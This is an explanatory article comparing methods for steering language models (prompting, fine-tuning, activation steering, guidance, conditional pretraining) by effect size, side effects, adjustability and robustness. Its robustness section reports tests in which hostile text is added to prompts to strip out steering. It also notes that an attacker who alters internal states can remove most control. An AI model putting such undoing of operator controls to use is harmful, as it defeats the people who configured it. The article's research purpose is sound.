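Conditional pretraining builds the control in from the start by labelling the texts a model first learns from. Earlier models used labels for a text's source, such as a website, or for its quality. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the advantage with a training set that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. A model without labels has to infer the source $f$ from the text so far, $c$:

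$$p(y_t \mid c) = \sum_f p(y_t \mid c, f)\, p(f \mid c).$$

Anyone who can add to the text can change the second factor. Suppose a slang word has a probability of 1% in Wikipedia and 30% in Reddit. If the text so far suggests a 10% chance of Reddit, the word's overall probability is 3.9%. If a few chatty sentences raise that chance to 90%, the word's probability rises to 27.1%. A model that receives the label "Wikipedia" as a separate input doesn't need to guess the source, so chatty sentences have less influence.

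Castillo and colleagues' main model, Mancelle-3B, uses 844 features of meaning instead of two sources. A separate part of the model processes the chosen features, and the part that generates the text takes the result as input but can't change it.

### The size of the effect

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning and several kinds of activation steering on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two small models from Google. Each method had to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the reply to an ordinary instruction. For prompting, a language model wrote a prompt for each of the 500 concepts in each test. The trained methods and difference of means, one of the activation steering methods, used up to 144 example replies per concept.

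A judge model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

or 0 if any of the three is 0. A fluent, relevant reply that never mentions the concept therefore scores 0, and one that mentions it weakly scores 1.5. The table averages the results for two layers of each model.

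| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (learned correction to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (learned direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting tied with LoReFT on the smaller model and clearly led on the larger one. It was the only method in the table that improved greatly with size, probably because larger models follow instructions better. But two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend, and a score of 1.07 out of 2 falls far short of reliable control.

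The method in the last row uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into thousands of features, each with its own direction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that its AxBench score understates how well it works. When they chose and labelled the features with a supervised procedure, the method scored close to LoRA's result on the benchmark. This is a large improvement, but LoRA itself scored below prompting on both models.

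AxBench's overall score can't show which method has the largest effect, because a method that forces the concept into an incoherent reply scores badly. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect separately with a larger benchmark called SteerScope, which tests 23 methods on the same two Gemma models using 15 metrics. The next table shows changes from the baseline output on Gemma-2-2B, for 50 concepts and instructions in English. Each score runs from 0 to 2.

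| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR (learned, at every layer) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Prompt written by a model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Prompting therefore has a smaller effect than the best of the trained methods, but not than the simplest form of activation steering. A-PSR, the method with the largest effect, also depends on prompting. It learns to imitate the effect of a prompt on the activations, and Yang and colleagues trained it with the same model-written prompts that they tested directly.

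The result also depends on the quality of the prompt. The fixed prompt used one sentence for every concept, which told the model to include related content even if the answer made no sense. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, wrote a separate prompt for each concept and could include examples. These prompts had a 25% larger effect than the fixed prompt and reduced relevance by about a third as much. LoRA looks like a clear improvement over the fixed prompt, with a larger effect for the same loss of relevance, but its effect is just slightly larger than that of the model-written prompts and it reduces relevance by almost three times as much. The experiment doesn't show whether the model-written prompts did better because of their examples, length or more specific wording.

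These results are limited evidence about goals such as "encourage bookings". Both Gemma models date from 2024 and were small even then. The models were meant to mention a concept, which a judge can check in the text, and nobody measured an effect on readers. In a check by Wu and colleagues, the judge's scores also correlated only moderately with people's (0.58), although the human raters agreed no better with one another.

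### Side effects

SteerScope measures side effects with 11 metrics, which cover relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, formatting instructions, truthfulness, social bias and the handling of harmful and harmless requests. Yang and colleagues divide the loss on each metric by the length of its scale, then average the 11 results into a composite score. A composite of 0.12 means that the metrics worsened by an average of 12% of their scales.

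A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. On both models, any activation method that had a larger effect than the model-written prompts also had greater composite side effects. This counts against the claim that prompting causes more side effects, though a user who needs the strongest possible effect may still prefer an activation method and accept the greater side effects.

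An equally weighted average could hide results that matter to a particular user, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights for the 11 metrics. When they sampled evenly from all possible weightings, in 99.8% of draws for the 2B model and 99.9% for the 9B model, no other method beat the model-written prompts on both effect and side effects. When they favoured weightings that concentrate on a few metrics, the figures fell to 89% and 92%. Someone who cares about only one or two metrics might therefore find a method that beats prompting on both counts.

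The choice of metrics may also favour prompting. Several use exam-style questions that leave little room for an extra concept. A model prompted to mention the Golden Gate Bridge can still pick answer B in a maths test, because it can treat the request as irrelevant, whereas the direction added in activation steering acts on every question. Being able to ignore an irrelevant request would be an advantage for a general assistant, but it matters less to a clinic that uses the model only for leaflets.

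In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, which covers activation steering alone, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) confirm that side effects are common. They used differences of means to steer three models toward about 50 behaviours each, and scored the replies on 67 behaviours. They kept the steering weak enough for the text to remain readable. Still, 33% to 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The median size of these effects was 0.20 to 0.25 points, depending on the model, on a scale from 1 to 4. Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects came from the particular directions rather than from steering in general.

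The side effects between two behaviors could also run in opposite directions. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which steering made the replies either more elaborate or more terse. Ong and colleagues used the unsteered model to predict whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease, and they were right in 68% to 78% of cases.

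The experiments didn't test prompts, which might produce many of the same side effects. A prompt asking for thoroughness would probably also lengthen the reply, just as requests for harder text made it more formal. The evidence supports the claim that prompting does less damage than other steering methods relative to its effect, but not that the damage is small.

### Adjusting the strength

Activation steering and guidance both have a numerical setting that a program can raise in small steps. In SteerScope, prompting had only one setting, while most of the activation methods had 14. This design treats a prompt's strength as fixed without testing whether users can adjust it. Users can make coarse adjustments by writing "slightly" or "much", or by adding more statements about a persona, as in the rewriting and persona tests.

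The strength of activation steering can be finely adjusted, but this doesn't guarantee fine control of the text. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million replies from three small models at many steering strengths. They counted a reply as a success if it answered the prompt coherently and showed the requested concept. The success rate rose and then fell as the strength increased. At low strengths the concept was often missing, and at high strengths the replies became incoherent. For example, when the concept was to include emojis, one answer to "What is machine learning?" consisted only of emojis.

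The range of useful strengths varied with the model, the concept and, to a lesser degree, the prompt. For some concepts, a small change in strength took the effect from too weak to too strong. A user may therefore have to try many settings for each goal. Overall success rates were between 11% and 23% across models and methods. These averages include many badly chosen strengths, so they understate what a careful user could achieve, but the success rate was low throughout the range. Simple features of form, such as writing in capitals, were harder to steer than personas or topics.

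Sanchez and colleagues found a similar limit with guidance. They used it to exaggerate the difference between a chatbot's default system message, which asks for an appropriate response, and versions that ask for something else, such as a sad response. At a guidance strength of 3, people in a blind test judged that the guided reply followed the system message better in 75% of comparisons, with no loss of relevance to the user's request. Relevance declined at strengths of 4 and above.

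That setting would be far too high for some other tasks. On programming problems, the smallest model tested solved 11.0% without guidance, 11.8% at a strength of 1.1 and 8.6% at 2. These models are from 2023 or earlier, and the chatbot often ignored its system message. A current model that already follows its system message may gain less from guidance.

The claim that prompting offers coarser adjustment is largely right about the input. It is unproven for the output, because none of these studies compared how closely each method could match a precise intermediate level, such as moderate reassurance in a leaflet. A program can increase $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.5, but the text may hardly change or may become incoherent.

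### Robustness to other text

A steered model may have to handle unfamiliar text or text written to undo the steering. SteerScope tests a mild form of the first problem by constructing the steering with English examples and then giving instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Prompting was the most robust method in this test on Gemma-2-2B. The model-written prompts kept all of their English improvement in the overall score, while LoRA and A-PSR each kept 92% and the difference of means kept 46%.

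The results were very different when Castillo and colleagues steered models toward 50 AxBench concepts and added hostile text, designed to remove the concept while leaving the reply usable. For Mancelle-3B, they derived the control features either from example texts or from a one-sentence description of the concept.

| Model | Steering method | Share of concept score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Prompt | 26% |
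| SmolLM3-3B | Prompt | 19% |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | Concept stated in the prompt | 85% |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | List of control features in the prompt | 73% |
| Mancelle-3B | Control features from examples | 92% |
| Mancelle-3B | Control features from a description | 88% |

The gap between 26% and 92% could be due to differences between the models rather than the steering method. Qwen and SmolLM were trained on over 10 trillion tokens, more than 20 times as many as Mancelle, and their developers had trained them much more extensively to follow instructions. A model that is good at following instructions may also be more likely to follow hostile ones.

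Pythia is closer to Mancelle in size and training. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same chat data as Mancelle, including conversations that taught it to follow a steering request in its prompt. With the concept stated in the prompt, Pythia steered more strongly than Mancelle before the hostile text appeared, and it kept 85% of its score afterwards. Placing a goal in the prompt therefore doesn't always make it fragile. The large losses in Qwen and SmolLM must be partly due to their training or to other differences between the models.

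But Pythia was less robust when Castillo and colleagues used other hostile text. In a second test, prompting failed for 21 of the 47 concepts it had successfully steered, compared with 2 of 37 for Mancelle with features from examples. In the harshest tests, the two fine-tuned versions of Pythia kept 33% to 42% of their scores, while Mancelle kept 81% to 92%.

The best check on the confound compares two smaller models trained on the same data with the same recipe, one with a separate control channel (412 million parameters) and one without (399 million). After various kinds of hostile text, the model with the channel had concept scores of 1.25 to 1.50 out of 2, while the other never scored above 0.83, even with whichever steering method worked best. This is good evidence that conditional pretraining improves robustness, although it comes from very small models and a single research team.

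The separate channel has limits too. An attacker who can alter Mancelle's internal states directly can remove most of the steering. Mancelle also does slightly worse than the fine-tuned Pythia on most general tests and far worse than Qwen. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mancelle scored 35%, Pythia 39% and Qwen 57%. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap with Pythia to the repeated use of a small training set. That explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

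The evidence therefore strongly supports the claim that prompting is less robust for hostile text, but not for a change of language. Even for hostile text, it doesn't show that goals have to be set outside the prompt. Training GPT-5-Mini to rank its instructions made it much more robust, even though operators still used ordinary system messages. Nobody has compared that approach with a separate control channel in the same model.

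### When a prompt is the sensible choice

Prompting is usually the right place to start when a goal is new, the input comes from trusted people and a small failure rate is acceptable. The user can add a sentence to the prompt in seconds and remove it if the output gets worse. Someone who uses a commercial chatbot may have no other option, since activation steering needs access to the model's internals and guidance needs its token probabilities. Guidance also roughly doubles the computation, because the model runs twice for every token.

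The other methods are also harder to apply when the goal is an effect on readers. A prompt only has to name the effect, but to steer by a difference of means toward more bookings, the clinic would need one set of leaflets that led patients to book and another that didn't. It probably has neither, and if it used reassuring leaflets instead, it would be steering the model toward reassurance.

Fine-tuning makes more sense when the clinic needs thousands of leaflets with the same goal and can score them reliably. Activation steering suits a researcher who runs an open model and needs a stronger effect than a prompt gives, provided they also check other properties of the text. If hostile text can enter the prompt through patients or outside documents, the clinic should choose a model trained to resist it and test the complete prompt against such text before using it. Few clinics could train a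 model like Mancelle, because the control channel has to be there from the start of pretraining.
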